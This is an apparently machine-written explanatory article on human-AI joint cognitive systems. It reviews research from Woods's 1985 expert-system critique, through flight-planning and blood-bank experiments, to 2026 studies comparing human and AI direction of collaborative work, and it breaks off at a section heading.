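# Human-AI joint cognitive systems: whether the human or the machine should direct problem solving, and what the evidence shows

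## What a joint cognitive system is, and the two roles a machine can play in it

A joint cognitive system is a set of people and machines that pursue a goal together and that researchers analyse and judge as one unit. Examples are a pilot with an autopilot and a physician with a program that suggests diagnoses. The idea belongs to cognitive systems engineering, a field of design and safety research that developed around nuclear control rooms, aircraft and hospitals. Much of the field's practical interest is in who directs the work. The machine can lead the person through a problem, requesting data and then delivering an answer, or the person can lead and use the machine for information, criticism or labour. Designers faced this choice with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied human specialists' rules of thumb, and they face it again with the AI systems of the 2020s.

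### Origins and basic terms

Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, observed that automation was moving operators from direct control of a plant towards supervision, maintenance and planning. *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’* (2017) recounts that he expected automated controls to eventually meet situations their designers had not anticipated. The supervisors would then have to diagnose the problem and improvise a response. He had in mind accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

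Erik Hollnagel and David Woods named the field of cognitive systems engineering in 1983. In their first paper on it, reprinted as *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), they reject breaking a man-machine system down into mechanical parts and propose the concept of a cognitive system: an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. People plainly qualify. *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* reproduces a passage of the paper which says that machines qualified "potentially if not actually", while a person and a machine taken as a whole definitely did. The pair can therefore be a cognitive system even when the machine alone is not. Hollnagel and Woods add that operators have a mental model of the machine, and that the machine's design contains an image of the operator. A program that accepts only laboratory values, for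 instance, gives users no way to enter their own suspicions. The designer's job is to match the image of the operator to the way real users think.

Later definitions are broader. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, reports that by 2005 Hollnagel and Woods defined a joint cognitive system as any cognitive system combined with other cognitive systems, or with the objects and rules it uses in its work. A nurse with a paper checklist would qualify. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of their two books on the subject, Bade (2008) stresses that they describe people and machines as acting together as one agent, whereas older accounts described interaction between two separate things. A designer cannot decide how to divide the work from such a broad concept alone, and needs narrower terms.

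*Directing* means deciding what the problem is, what to do next and when the work is done. In the *machine as guide* role, the machine directs, and the person supplies data, carries out steps and accepts or rejects the answer. In the *machine as staff resource* role, the person directs, and the machine supplies information, criticism or labour on request. A person can make the final decision without directing the work, as when a physician can reject a program's diagnosis but has no say in which facts the program uses.

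Whether a person can direct in practice depends a good deal on how the machine behaves. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. *Observability* is how well a user can see what the machine is doing, on what basis, and whether it fits the situation. *Directability* is how easily a user can change what the machine is doing while it works. An off switch gives crude directability, and a navigation program that lets the driver rule out one road and keep the rest of the route gives more. The paper includes a view of what the machine will do next in observability. It is useful to treat that separately as *predictability*, which is how well a user can foresee the machine's next actions and where it will fail. A cockpit display may show the autopilot's current mode clearly and still leave the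 pilot unable to tell when the mode will change.

Two more terms describe Rasmussen's worry. *Unanticipated variability* refers to differences between real situations and those the designers planned for, and *brittleness* to a sudden drop in performance when a case falls outside what a system was built for. To tell whether a machine helps at all, we need the *unaided baseline*, which is how well people do the same task without it. *Complementarity* is a stricter standard, which requires the pair to do better than either the person or the machine alone.

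### Woods's computer consultant

Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), applied this way of thinking to the expert systems of the day. He did not examine a particular product. He described a hypothetical "computer consultant" and left his readers to judge how closely real systems resembled it. A session with the consultant has five steps:

1. The user starts the session.
2. The machine controls the gathering of data, and the user supplies what it requests.
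3. The machine offers a solution, often a list of possible diagnoses with a likelihood for each.
4. The user may request an explanation, which usually amounts to a justification of the solution.
5. The user accepts the solution and acts on it, or overrides it.

In such a project, designers focus on building a machine that is usually right. They typically leave the user to supply it with data from the world and carry out its decisions. The usual question of interface design is how to connect the machine to its user. Woods observed that it had become how to use the human to connect the machine to its environment. The person gathers data, the machine solves the problem, and the person then filters out bad solutions.

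Developers of these systems knew that users often declined to adopt the machine's solutions. They tended to treat this as a problem of "user acceptance", separate from the quality of the machine, and looked for remedies that left its reasoning unchanged. One was to bundle the expert program with useful extras such as data-entry forms and standard reports. Another, which Woods cites with evident disapproval, was to let physicians type in the facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them. He thought that users' reluctance was very often a symptom of a fault in how the design coupled person and machine, such as the machine's control of the session.

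Even the solution is less definite than it looks. Suppose the machine lists four diseases with a likelihood score beside each. The user still has to decide whether to act on the most likely disease or on a less likely one that would be deadly if untreated. According to Woods, the methods that produced such scores usually supported only ranking the diseases by likelihood, but the display presented the scores as measurements on an even scale. A user might then think the size of the gap between two scores was meaningful when it wasn't.

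### The four objections

Woods first considers responsibility. The human is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Woods expected some users to always reject the output, if necessary by finding grounds to call the machine unreliable, and others to never override it because the consequences for them of an error made against its advice would be too serious. He called this the responsibility-authority double bind. It seldom arises when people refer a problem to a human specialist, because they generally hand over authority and responsibility together. By 1985, researchers had already observed the double bind with decision aids that did not use AI, and in industrial automation whose designers had neglected the operator's new role as supervisor.

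A user who has real authority and wants to exercise it, however, must tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones. Woods noted that very little was known about how well people do this, though he and Robert Sorkin had begun to model the task with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. Users might notice that an answer looks odd for the type of problem, or remember that the machine tends to go wrong in a certain situation, but the consultant's design doesn't help them do either. Woods quotes a complaint from the chip industry about a layout program that takes over the whole job of wiring a circuit and finishes with five wires unconnected. The engineer has to fix them but does not know why the program put the parts where it did, and so must think the entire problem through again from the start. In the terms above, the program has poor observability, and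 the engineer discovers this when the program has failed and he or she has to take over.

The third objection is that recognising a wrong answer takes expertise, which people keep up by solving problems, and the machine now does that for them. The same question had already come up in process control, where operators need to keep their manual skills so they can take over when the automation breaks down. Woods had also heard developers worry that a series of good explanations would teach competitors how their product worked. Some dismissed explanations that might make employees better diagnosticians, for fear that the employees would leave and compete with the firm.

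A careful user might get around the filtering problem by working out a solution independently and comparing it with the machine's. The person and the machine then both solve the same problem, an arrangement Woods called redundant, by analogy with equipment reliability. A second identical pump protects a plant against a random breakdown of the first, but not against a design flaw they share. A pump of another type may protect against either. In a diverse human-machine system, the machine contributes something different in kind from what the person does, such as tracking a treatment's side effects while the physician weighs the diagnosis. Woods thought redundancy might be appropriate where the problem is human inconsistency or lapses of memory, but he complained that designers adopted it without first asking what the problem was.

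These points led Woods to predict that the user and consultant together would probably perform no better than the machine alone, and might perform worse. Experiments can test this claim about complementarity.

### What human advisers do well and badly

Woods drew on studies of people advising people for his alternative. In 1980 James Alty and Michael Coombs published two papers on the face-to-face help that universities gave to computer users. In the unsatisfactory encounters, the adviser was firmly in control, much like the computer consultant. The adviser asked for specific information, considered it and offered a solution, with little explanation of how he or she had reached it. This usually solved the user's immediate problem but often left the underlying one unsolved.

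The more successful encounters were between an experienced computer user with a task to accomplish and a specialist in the local system. They shared control while they worked out which facts mattered and what the problem really was, and each stepped outside their own field to do so. Woods concluded that good advice includes helping the user formulate the problem and test a plan. An adviser should be able to answer questions such as what would happen if the user took a certain step, what side effects it would have, and what must be in place beforehand.

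The studies support shared control less strongly than this contrast might suggest. Users in the successful encounters were more knowledgeable as well as sharing control, and Woods's account does not separate the two effects. Sharing control may have improved the advice, or users' experience may have both improved the advice and enabled them to share control. A university help desk also differs considerably from an expert system for medicine or engineering, so the findings may not apply there.

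Woods argued that the consultant's design assumes an incompetent user, an assumption he called "almost always unwarranted". He thought the person and the machine were more often partial experts with overlapping knowledge. The person may be a generalist who integrates advice from several specialised programs, or a specialist working on a problem that borders another field. In either case, how their knowledge relates matters more than which of them is the better solver overall.

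"Consultant" can mean someone who takes over a problem that is beyond the client, or a source of information for someone who remains in charge, functioning "more as a staff member". A machine in the second role would warn users that a plan lacks some precondition, remind them of relevant facts, and report likely consequences. Woods saw two ways to build such a machine. One is a critiquing program, which takes the user's own plan as input and comments on it, as ATTENDING already did for physicians' management plans. The other is a graphic display that shows the structure of the problem, so that users can see for themselves where a plan will run into difficulty.

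### Finding what limits the present work

Woods thought designers should find the bottleneck in the present work before choosing either type of machine, because otherwise they risk solving the wrong problem. He did not think that disappointing human diagnosis was enough reason to build a diagnosing machine. An automated system may well be the solution if the environment is dangerous to people, but people who cannot find the relevant data among hundreds of readings need help directing their attention.

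In fixation, for example, a diagnostician forms a hypothesis from an early symptom, stops looking for others and explains away later evidence that does not fit. A machine that announces its own diagnosis might not help. If it names the same disease, the diagnostician has even less reason to look further. If it names another, the diagnostician must choose between two candidates and may leave other possibilities unexplored. Woods only asked whether such a machine would broaden or narrow the search, but his approach suggests a different tool, which would list the findings that the current hypothesis fails to explain or the rival hypotheses that nobody has yet ruled out. This tool may be less technically impressive than a diagnosing machine, but it addresses fixation directly.

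### Why builders put the machine in charge

The builders of expert systems had good reasons for their preference. Bruce Buchanan, one of the pioneers, started from the premise that "Expertise is a scarce resource". His paper *Expert Systems*, written for the planners of NASA's space station, lists situations in which building such a system makes sense. Specialists may be too few or too far from the site of the problem. Technicians may be poorly trained and leave quickly, or the only person who understands a machine may be about to retire. Similarly, a rural physician may see a rare disorder once in a career, while specialists at a university hospital see it often. A program that contains the specialists' knowledge could spare the patient a long journey. The physician may not know which questions to ask, so it is not obvious that he or she should direct the session.

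MYCIN, the best-known system of the period, shows that there were also technical causes. A team at Stanford developed it in the 1970s to advise physicians on the choice of antibiotics. Its knowledge was expressed in rules of the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C". *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that the program mostly reasoned backwards. It started from a goal such as establishing C, looked for rules that would establish it, and worked back to the data it needed, which it then asked the physician to enter. With this method, the program's search naturally sets the order of the conversation.

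The MYCIN team's first idea was a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones, which would have been much closer to Woods's member of staff than MYCIN was. Such a monitor would have needed an expert's knowledge and data from three separate computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. The team instead began to model the program on human infectious disease consultants, with physicians typing in the data. Physicians were given this role partly because it avoided the difficulty of linking the computers, at least for a while.

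The builders also considered the user. The MYCIN team made the ability to explain and justify recommendations one of its three original goals. Buchanan described most working expert systems as "intelligent assistants" that help people think through a problem without taking over every part of it. He reported that MYCIN's conclusions had been as good as those of Stanford's own specialists. As Woods would point out, this result concerns the machine alone. But if a machine is much better than its users, users who accept everything it recommends will do well most of the time, whether or not they are in a double bind. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much relevant knowledge the users in a given workplace have and how often the machine fails in ways that they could catch.

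Woods's article drew on studies of human advice, experience with industrial automation and some early mathematical models. It reported no experiment that compared the machine as staff resource with the machine as guide on the same task, so it could not settle the case for either. Woods later wrote, in a line that Sanderson quotes, that "designs are hypotheses about how artifacts shape cognition and collaboration", and both roles were such hypotheses in 1985. Woods and his colleagues soon observed technicians working with an actual expert system.

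### The term in 2025 and 2026

Forty years later, researchers still use the term, now often as "human-AI joint cognitive system", alongside several competing terms. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review of the language in this area, finds three research traditions that developed in parallel with limited contact: one on cyborgs and cybernetics, one on joint or distributed cognition, and a newer one on hybrid intelligence. Many researchers prefer the term "human-AI teaming". *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* defines this as people and AI agents working interdependently towards shared objectives, and makes complementarity the aim.

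Recent frameworks that keep the older term give the machine a higher standing than Woods did. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes two cognitive agents that collaborate under human leadership, and applies this to drivers who share control with an AI in the car. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) likewise describes a partnership in which humans hold "ultimate authority". A Chinese review, *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026), goes furthest by treating the human and the AI as partners of equal cognitive status, though it still reserves the dominant position and the final decision for the human. Giving humans final authority does not settle how the work is divided. The user of Woods's computer consultant also had the final decision, but had no part in defining the problem or choosing the next step.

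Some of the criticism comes from the field's own founders. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to the widely shared view of humans as components of a work system, which they trace back to Newton's mechanics and an eighteenth-century treatise on man as a machine. Their objection applies to any diagram that shows "human" and "AI" as two boxes with arrows between them. Engineers also have no generic design "cookbook" for human-automation interaction, according to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, which recommends combining a framework for describing who does what with another for designing displays.

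Medicine has taken up the idea in a form close to the original. *From Joint Cognitive Systems to Human–AI Joint Cognitive Systems* (2026), published in a nursing journal in January, critiques the framework and applies it to risk assessment in obstetric anaesthesia. In September, Greengrass (2026) argued in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that designers should evaluate the "joint clinician-AI system" instead of the model's output alone. Clinical AI now matches or exceeds clinicians on some diagnostic benchmarks, which makes the old assumption of an inferior user more plausible than it was in 1985. Even so, Greengrass shares several of Woods's concerns. An early recommendation from the machine may stop the clinician from looking for alternatives, and a clinician who leaves the reasoning to AI may lose the skill to judge it. Greengrass adds that trainees may never acquire that skill,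 or may absorb the machine's errors as their own knowledge. He proposes keeping some of the diagnostic work for the clinician in each case, and later checking how well the same clinician performs without the AI.

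## What happened when expert systems guided technicians, flight planners and blood-bank staff

Woods described a hypothetical computer consultant in 1985. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reported on technicians of varying experience who used a real expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. In both, the program directed the session and its user gathered the data.

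In practice, the technicians ran into situations outside the program's competence, special conditions, and instructions that left out details they needed, and they had to recover from errors. Suppose an instruction to check a voltage doesn't mention that the motor has to be running. A technician who measures it with the motor off enters a misleading value, and the program continues down the wrong branch. Someone who knows how the device works may notice that the next test makes no sense and go back, but a technician who only follows instructions will probably continue until the program runs out of tests or names the wrong part.

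Roth and colleagues found that technicians needed substantial knowledge and had to participate actively to get past such trouble, although the system had been designed as if neither would be necessary. They concluded that the machine should help people solve their own problems, and that people should manage it as one source of knowledge among several.

The study is more useful for explaining why guidance breaks down than for choosing a replacement. It examined a program that guided technicians, so it does not show how the same technicians would have done with a program that answered their questions or criticised their plans. Technicians who know the equipment well are also more likely to take the initiative, so the effects of knowledge and initiative are hard to separate, as with the experienced computer users at the university help desks. To compare designs, researchers need to give similar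 people the same problems and vary what the machine does.

### Three versions of a flight-planning program

Layton, Smith and McCoy did this with airline pilots in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). En-route flight planning means changing an aircraft's route after take-off because of weather, traffic, a medical emergency or a mechanical failure. Crews rarely fly the original plan exactly. A new route has to be safe and reasonably comfortable without wasting time or fuel, and the weather may change before the aircraft gets there.

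The researchers built a program called the Flight-Planning Test Bed, which ran on a Macintosh with two colour monitors. One monitor showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the possible routes, and current weather or a one-hour forecast. The other showed the details of each leg and compared up to four routes by arrival time, flying time, distance and remaining fuel. The program came in three versions:

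- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that routes pass through. The computer worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes.
- **Constraints and sketching.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one, using default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The pilot still had all the tools of the other two versions.

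Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines volunteered. They had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. The researchers assigned ten at random to each version, trained them for about an hour and a half, and gave them four cases in the same order. The pilots thought aloud as they worked. Neither flying experience nor computer experience appeared related to how well they did.

None of the three versions quite matches Woods's consultant, because even with the automatic suggestion, pilots could look at any of the data and draw any route they liked. That gave them much more control than a technician who answers a program's questions. The sketching-only version is a fairly pure example of the machine as staff resource, since the computer only reports the consequences of routes the pilot proposes. In the automatic version, the computer proposes a route first, which is one part of directing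 the work.

### What the computer's suggestions improved

In the first case, thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland, Oregon, to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but by different routes. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the one the computer suggested. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched routes chose that one, and six stayed further north, a safer distance from the storm. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.004).

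The think-aloud records suggest a reason. At one fix, a pilot going around the storm had to continue past it or start turning towards the destination. The sketching pilots had to choose each leg themselves, so they zoomed in there and could see that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm. Some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Eighteen of the 20 pilots in the other groups looked at the computer's finished route on the national map and decided it looked fine.

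Layton and colleagues thought that calling this "overreliance" explained very little. In their account, the sketching tool prompted pilots to think about uncertainty because it led them to a particular display when they had a particular choice to make. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions might discourage such thinking, but when they designed the case they did not notice that this applied to the first storm. They concluded that designers should work through specific scenarios in detail and also test their designs on users, because it is easy to make a general prediction and then fail to apply it.

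Every route the pilots chose in this case was reasonable, so the sketching group's extra caution was not clearly better. Two of the sketching pilots left the original route too late and wasted fuel, a mistake the computer's route avoided.

The second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, showed the advantage of computer-generated routes more clearly. The storm to the south looked smaller, but there were headwinds on that side and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots and nobody in the automatic group went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots did not realise they would be flying into a headwind because they had not looked at the wind display, which the program showed only on request.

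When there are many possible routes and many displays, people can easily miss a good option that a computer can find in seconds by searching thoroughly. This is a drawback of putting the person in charge, and Woods's article barely addressed it.

### One pilot and a poor suggestion

For the third case, the researchers chose a situation in which the computer's automatic suggestion would be poor. The flight was from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. Some reached 43,000 feet, while the aircraft could fly no higher than 33,000. The computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storms, although a western route was safer. Summer storms in Texas are changeable, and these two could have merged. The program did not account for this because it treated the forecast as certain.

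One pilot in the automatic group, whom the paper calls A9, had accepted the computer's suggestions in both earlier cases after some checks, and both had been sound. In the third case he compared the eastern route with the original on arrival time, fuel and turbulence before looking at any weather information, and then compared the two on weather. So far he had judged the computer's proposal only against a route that everyone knew was bad.

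He sketched an alternative western route that left the original one at Amarillo and went by way of Roswell, New Mexico. When he checked it for turbulence, the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the eastern route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer a western route to the plan he had selected.

A9 looked at the data, produced a rival plan and had full authority to choose it. But he dropped that plan because of a single fault, then returned to the computer's route without checking it for the danger that mattered most. Several others in his group did much the same. Psychologists use the term "elimination by aspects" for the shortcut of discarding an option when it fails on one criterion, without weighing it as a whole against the alternatives. An option already on the screen can then be chosen simply because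 it is the only one left.

A pilot in the constraints group, C8, handled a similar problem differently. He asked the computer for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, and it gave him the same eastern route. He then sketched a western route and, like A9, found moderate turbulence near the end, so he raised the planned altitude on the affected leg. He examined the weather trends and a second western route before choosing the first, knowing he might have to change it later. The fault that led A9 to reject his western route may therefore have been at least partly fixable.

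### How much harm the suggestion did

In all, four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the poor eastern route, compared with three in the constraints group and one in the sketching group. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describe the same result by saying that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares only four pilots with one. With groups of ten, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Layton and colleagues end their paper by observing that a design could induce 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. This somewhat overstates the effect, since one of the ten sketching pilots chose the route without any suggestion.

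The case of that pilot, S6, suggests that keeping the person involved is not enough. He zoomed in on the area around Denver and saw some forecast storms south of Pueblo, although the current weather showed none there. He avoided them by going further east, then picked each following leg by comparing only the next few fixes, which took him between the two severe storms. Like A9, he said afterwards that the western route was better. Another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

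The number of alternatives that pilots considered does not explain the result either. In the first case, the sketching group explored the most. In the third case, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. Yet the automatic group chose the poor route most often in that case, so counting alternatives would have been a misleading way to audit the pilots' decisions.

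The fourth case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, showed no clear effect of the design. A northern route was slightly faster and used about 2% less fuel, but it went against the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of a storm. Seven pilots in the automatic group and five in each of the other groups went north. Layton and colleagues thought the suggestion might have made less difference because there were fewer possible routes. They considered the pilots' disagreement reasonable, with some willing to use a little more fuel for a wider margin of safety, and argued that a program should let people create their own plans even when it offers suggestions.

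The four cases are much better evidence that a computer's proposal changes what people choose than that it makes their choices worse. The effect on choice was large in the first case, where it did no harm, and significant in the second, where it helped. Harm appeared in one case, which involved few people and which the researchers had selected for that purpose. We cannot tell from four hand-picked cases how the benefits compare with the harm in real operations, because that depends on how often the computer makes a poor suggestion and how serious the consequences are.

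The experiment also provides weaker evidence about the timing of the computer's advice than its design might suggest. Pilots who had to ask for a route chose much the same routes as those who received one automatically, perhaps because those who had to ask often did so early. One pilot in the constraints group, for example, looked at the radar, decided to go north, and immediately had the computer find the route. A fairer test would prevent the computer from proposing anything until the pilot had worked out a plan.

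*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on the results from both pilots and dispatchers. They concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. They questioned the usual "safety valve" for brittle programs, which is to have a person make the final decision. If the program has already influenced the person's view, the person's check is less independent than it looks. Including dispatchers makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to pilots. But both groups used the same program, so the results may still depend on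 its particular displays and weakness.

Layton and colleagues proposed design changes but did not recommend removing the computer's suggestions. One change was to show the best route in each general direction, such as one north and one south of a storm, so that the user would have to look at the data to choose between them. Another was to warn the user when a route came too close to a developing storm. They noted that users might still fixate on the computer's options and miss a better one. In A9's case, a well-planned western route shown beside the eastern one might have been enough, since he already leaned that way.

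### Criticising the person's answer

A critiquing program, one form of staff resource that Woods had suggested, reverses the order of work by having the person propose a solution first. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, considers such critics suitable for open-ended work where a program can't be given complete knowledge, or where users are unwilling to hand over the decision.

A critic can work with limited knowledge because checking one condition is often much easier than solving the whole problem. For example, a program that can't plan a good route can still check whether a route leaves the aircraft with the required fuel at landing, and warn the pilot if it doesn't. A program that plans the route has to get everything important right.

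The best-known early test came from hospital blood banks. Before a transfusion, staff have to find out whether the patient has antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells, because a mistake can make the transfusion dangerous. They mix the patient's serum or plasma with test cells that have known surface markers and see which ones react. An antibody becomes less likely if cells carrying its target marker do not react, and more likely if the pattern of reactions fits. This is harder to work out when reactions are weak or when the patient has several antibodies, since one may hide another.

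In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared medical technologists who solved antibody identification cases using a critiquing expert system with technologists who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

This is stronger statistical evidence of a benefit than anything in the flight-planning study, and it supports the idea that a machine can improve people's work without doing it for them. The study compared a critic with no help at all, which is the right comparison for deciding whether the tool is worth having. But to show that a critic is better than a guide, the researchers would also have needed a group that received the program's own answer at the start, because some of the improvement might have come from any competent program, whatever its role.

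A result pooled over four cases also cannot show what happens when a case goes beyond the program's knowledge, where the order of work probably matters most. If a critic has no rule that applies, it gives no warning, and the technologist still has their own complete answer. A guide without an applicable rule may offer nothing, or may give a wrong answer to someone who has not yet thought about the case. This is a good argument for critics, but it depends on technologists knowing that the absence of a warning does not confirm their answer. Those who are used to being warned about every mistake may assume that it does.

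A critic can also raise mistaken objections, because changing a program's role does not correct its false assumptions. Suppose the flight-planning program had criticised routes instead of proposing them, but had still treated forecasts as certain. It would probably have objected to A9's western route because of the turbulence and found nothing wrong with the eastern one. A9 would at least not have started with the eastern route on his screen, but if he had drawn it himself, as S6 did, the program would not have objected.

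A critic also doesn't save much labour, because the person has to do the work before the program can criticise it. In the third case, some of the sketching pilots made six attempts at a route. A warning after each attempt would have shown them what to fix, but they would still have had to find the next route themselves. There may not be time for this in an emergency, when a critic is a poor substitute for a program that can quickly produce a few sound options.

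### Whether the findings apply to present AI

The machines in these studies used explicit rules and search procedures, and some of their weaknesses came from that technology. A modern route planner can compare many forecasts, whereas the Flight-Planning Test Bed used one. A modern language model can often interpret a user's vague description or flag an unclear instruction, which might have helped Roth's technicians. The error rates of these old programs, and the frequency of any particular failure, are therefore not good estimates for current systems.

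The findings about people are more likely to apply to current systems. A9 compared the first proposal with a bad alternative, found one fault in his own plan and returned to what was on the screen. None of this depended on how the computer had produced its route, so the same could happen with a route from a neural network. A more reliable machine might make it more likely, because the user would have seen fewer poor suggestions. This inference comes from a small study and needs testing with those systems.

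Airlines now use AI to suggest routes, and real dispatchers have followed the computer's suggestions less often than the pilots in the first case did. Alaska Airlines tried the Flyways program for six months from mid-2020, and its dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, according to Aerospace America. Flyways alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route, so they have usually begun to think about the flight before a suggestion arrives. Without knowing how good the rejected suggestions were, it is unclear whether the dispatchers were good at rejecting unsuitable routes or turned down many that would have saved fuel.

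*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) returns to the question of whether a program should recommend anything at all. It compares two kinds of support for pilots who may have to change their plans. One gives a recommendation in an emergency, and the pilot has to reason backwards from it to see whether it makes sense. The other gives no recommendation, to avoid biasing pilots, but helps them evaluate their surroundings continuously, including during normal flight. The second design takes the sketching-only idea further, because it starts helping before there is a problem to solve.

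Some recent laboratory systems reverse AIDA's order, so the software goes first and staff check its output. Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *From Intake to Interpretation* (2026) describes software that reads the labels and paperwork for incoming samples and proposes where to send them. Technologists verify the proposal before the case moves on. In *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021), laboratory staff reviewed a neural network's predictions about which blood samples had come from the wrong patient and made the final decision. Letting the machine go first may make sense for routine sorting, where the volume is high and a second look is quick. But AIDA's success is not evidence for this arrangement, because AIDA's users worked on the case themselves before the program commented.

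## Choosing who directs: experiments that put people or AI in charge

The pilot directed the work in all three versions of the flight-planning program, which differed only in how much of a route the computer proposed. Since 2025, researchers have also tried putting the AI in charge. A language model can both write and follow instructions, so an experiment can swap the human's and the AI's roles while keeping much of the task the same.

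People directed much better than AI in one large experiment, but AI directed better than human experts in another. There is also disagreement about whether people should direct even if AI does it better.

### Leadership as a principle and as a bottleneck

The case for permanent human leadership comes mainly from human-centred AI, a design approach that aims to extend people's abilities instead of replacing them. Xu and Gao (2024), in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, accept AI as a teammate but have humans lead the team with ultimate authority. Critics of the word "teammate", such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, fear it will lead to designs in which people lose control, and would prefer designers to think of AI as a "super tool". Xu and Gao answer that members of human teams also differ in authority and responsibility, so a teammate need not be an equal.

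Wei Xu gives further reasons in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*. AI output can be biased and hard to predict, public databases list thousands of AI accidents and incidents, and organisations often lack a way to establish who is accountable for a failure. These reasons would still apply to an AI that outperformed all its users, so an experiment on performance can't refute them. Xu also maintains that machines cannot imitate people's higher-order thinking, which is an empirical claim that may stop being true.

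The argument supports giving humans final authority better than it supports having them direct the work. In self-driving cars, Xu and Gao want the human to lead at least up to Level 4, where the car drives itself only in certain conditions. For a Level 5 car, which can drive itself anywhere, they describe only one role for the human, which is final control in an emergency, for instance by remote link.

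Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, argue that human leadership becomes a bottleneck once the AI is more capable than the person. Usually, the person breaks the task down, decides when to call on the AI and combines the results. People have limited attention and memory, work inconsistently and take time to respond, which limits the speed and quality of the whole job. Tang and colleagues draw on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which collaboration often reduced performance when the AI was better than the human at the task. They propose that the AI should run the workflow and call on the person much as it would call on a search engine, when it needs a preference, private information or permission.

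In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for whole projects. Their "Manager Agent" would turn a goal into linked tasks, assign them to people and AI systems, track progress and change the plan when something goes wrong. The researchers expect this to spare people the mental work of coordination.

Both proposals leave the goal and the final say with people. Masters and colleagues leave high-level objectives and oversight with a human, and Tang and colleagues' system must obtain approval for decisions that call for human responsibility. They disagree about who should plan the steps in between and keep track of them. Users seem to make the same distinction. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people judge separately how much work an AI should carry out, how closely they want to stay involved, how much the AI should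 lead, and who should make the consequential decisions. "Who leads?" is therefore too broad a question for an experiment, and some of the apparent conflict comes from researchers answering different parts of it.

### Changing the director but not the worker

The clearest way to compare directors is to keep the worker the same and change only who gives the instructions. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) did this in 20 experiments with 737 people, reported in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*. "Vibe coding" means programming by telling an AI in ordinary language what you want. The task was to recreate a picture of an animal, such as a cat or a giraffe, in SVG, a language that describes images as code.

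Each picture went through 15 rounds. In a typical round, a *selector* compared the latest version with the one before and kept whichever looked more like the original. An *instructor* then wrote what to change, and an AI revised the code. In every condition, that AI was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In the main comparison, people filled both roles for 30 series of pictures, and GPT-5 filled both for another 30. People who took no part in the directing rated how closely the results resembled the originals.

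After the first round, human-directed and GPT-5-directed pictures scored about the same. Ratings then rose over the rounds when people directed (r = 0.25) and fell when GPT-5 did (r = −0.23). Both trends were modest, with a lot of scatter, but by the last round the human-directed pictures were rated a full point higher, a very large difference compared with the variation between pictures (d = 1.49). Different people usually directed successive rounds, so the human-directed pictures might have benefited from having several contributors. Hu and colleagues checked this with ten people who each directed their pictures alone from start to finish, and those ratings rose as well.

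The researchers also tested more ordinary explanations for the decline. GPT-5's instructions averaged 755 words, compared with 18 for people, but limiting them to 10, 20 or 30 words did not stop the decline. GPT-5 had also been given the code of the current version but not the picture, so the researchers varied what it was given. With only the picture, its scores neither fell nor rose, and it finished 0.59 points behind the people. With both, its scores fell again.

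The remaining difference was in content. People mostly wrote what to change, using words like "make", "body" and "head" for every animal. GPT-5 mostly described the animal in the original picture, including the texture of its fur and the lighting. If the cat's head is too small, the coder can act directly on "make the head bigger", but a long, accurate description of a cat leaves the coder to work out which detail is wrong in the current version.

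### Dividing the director's job

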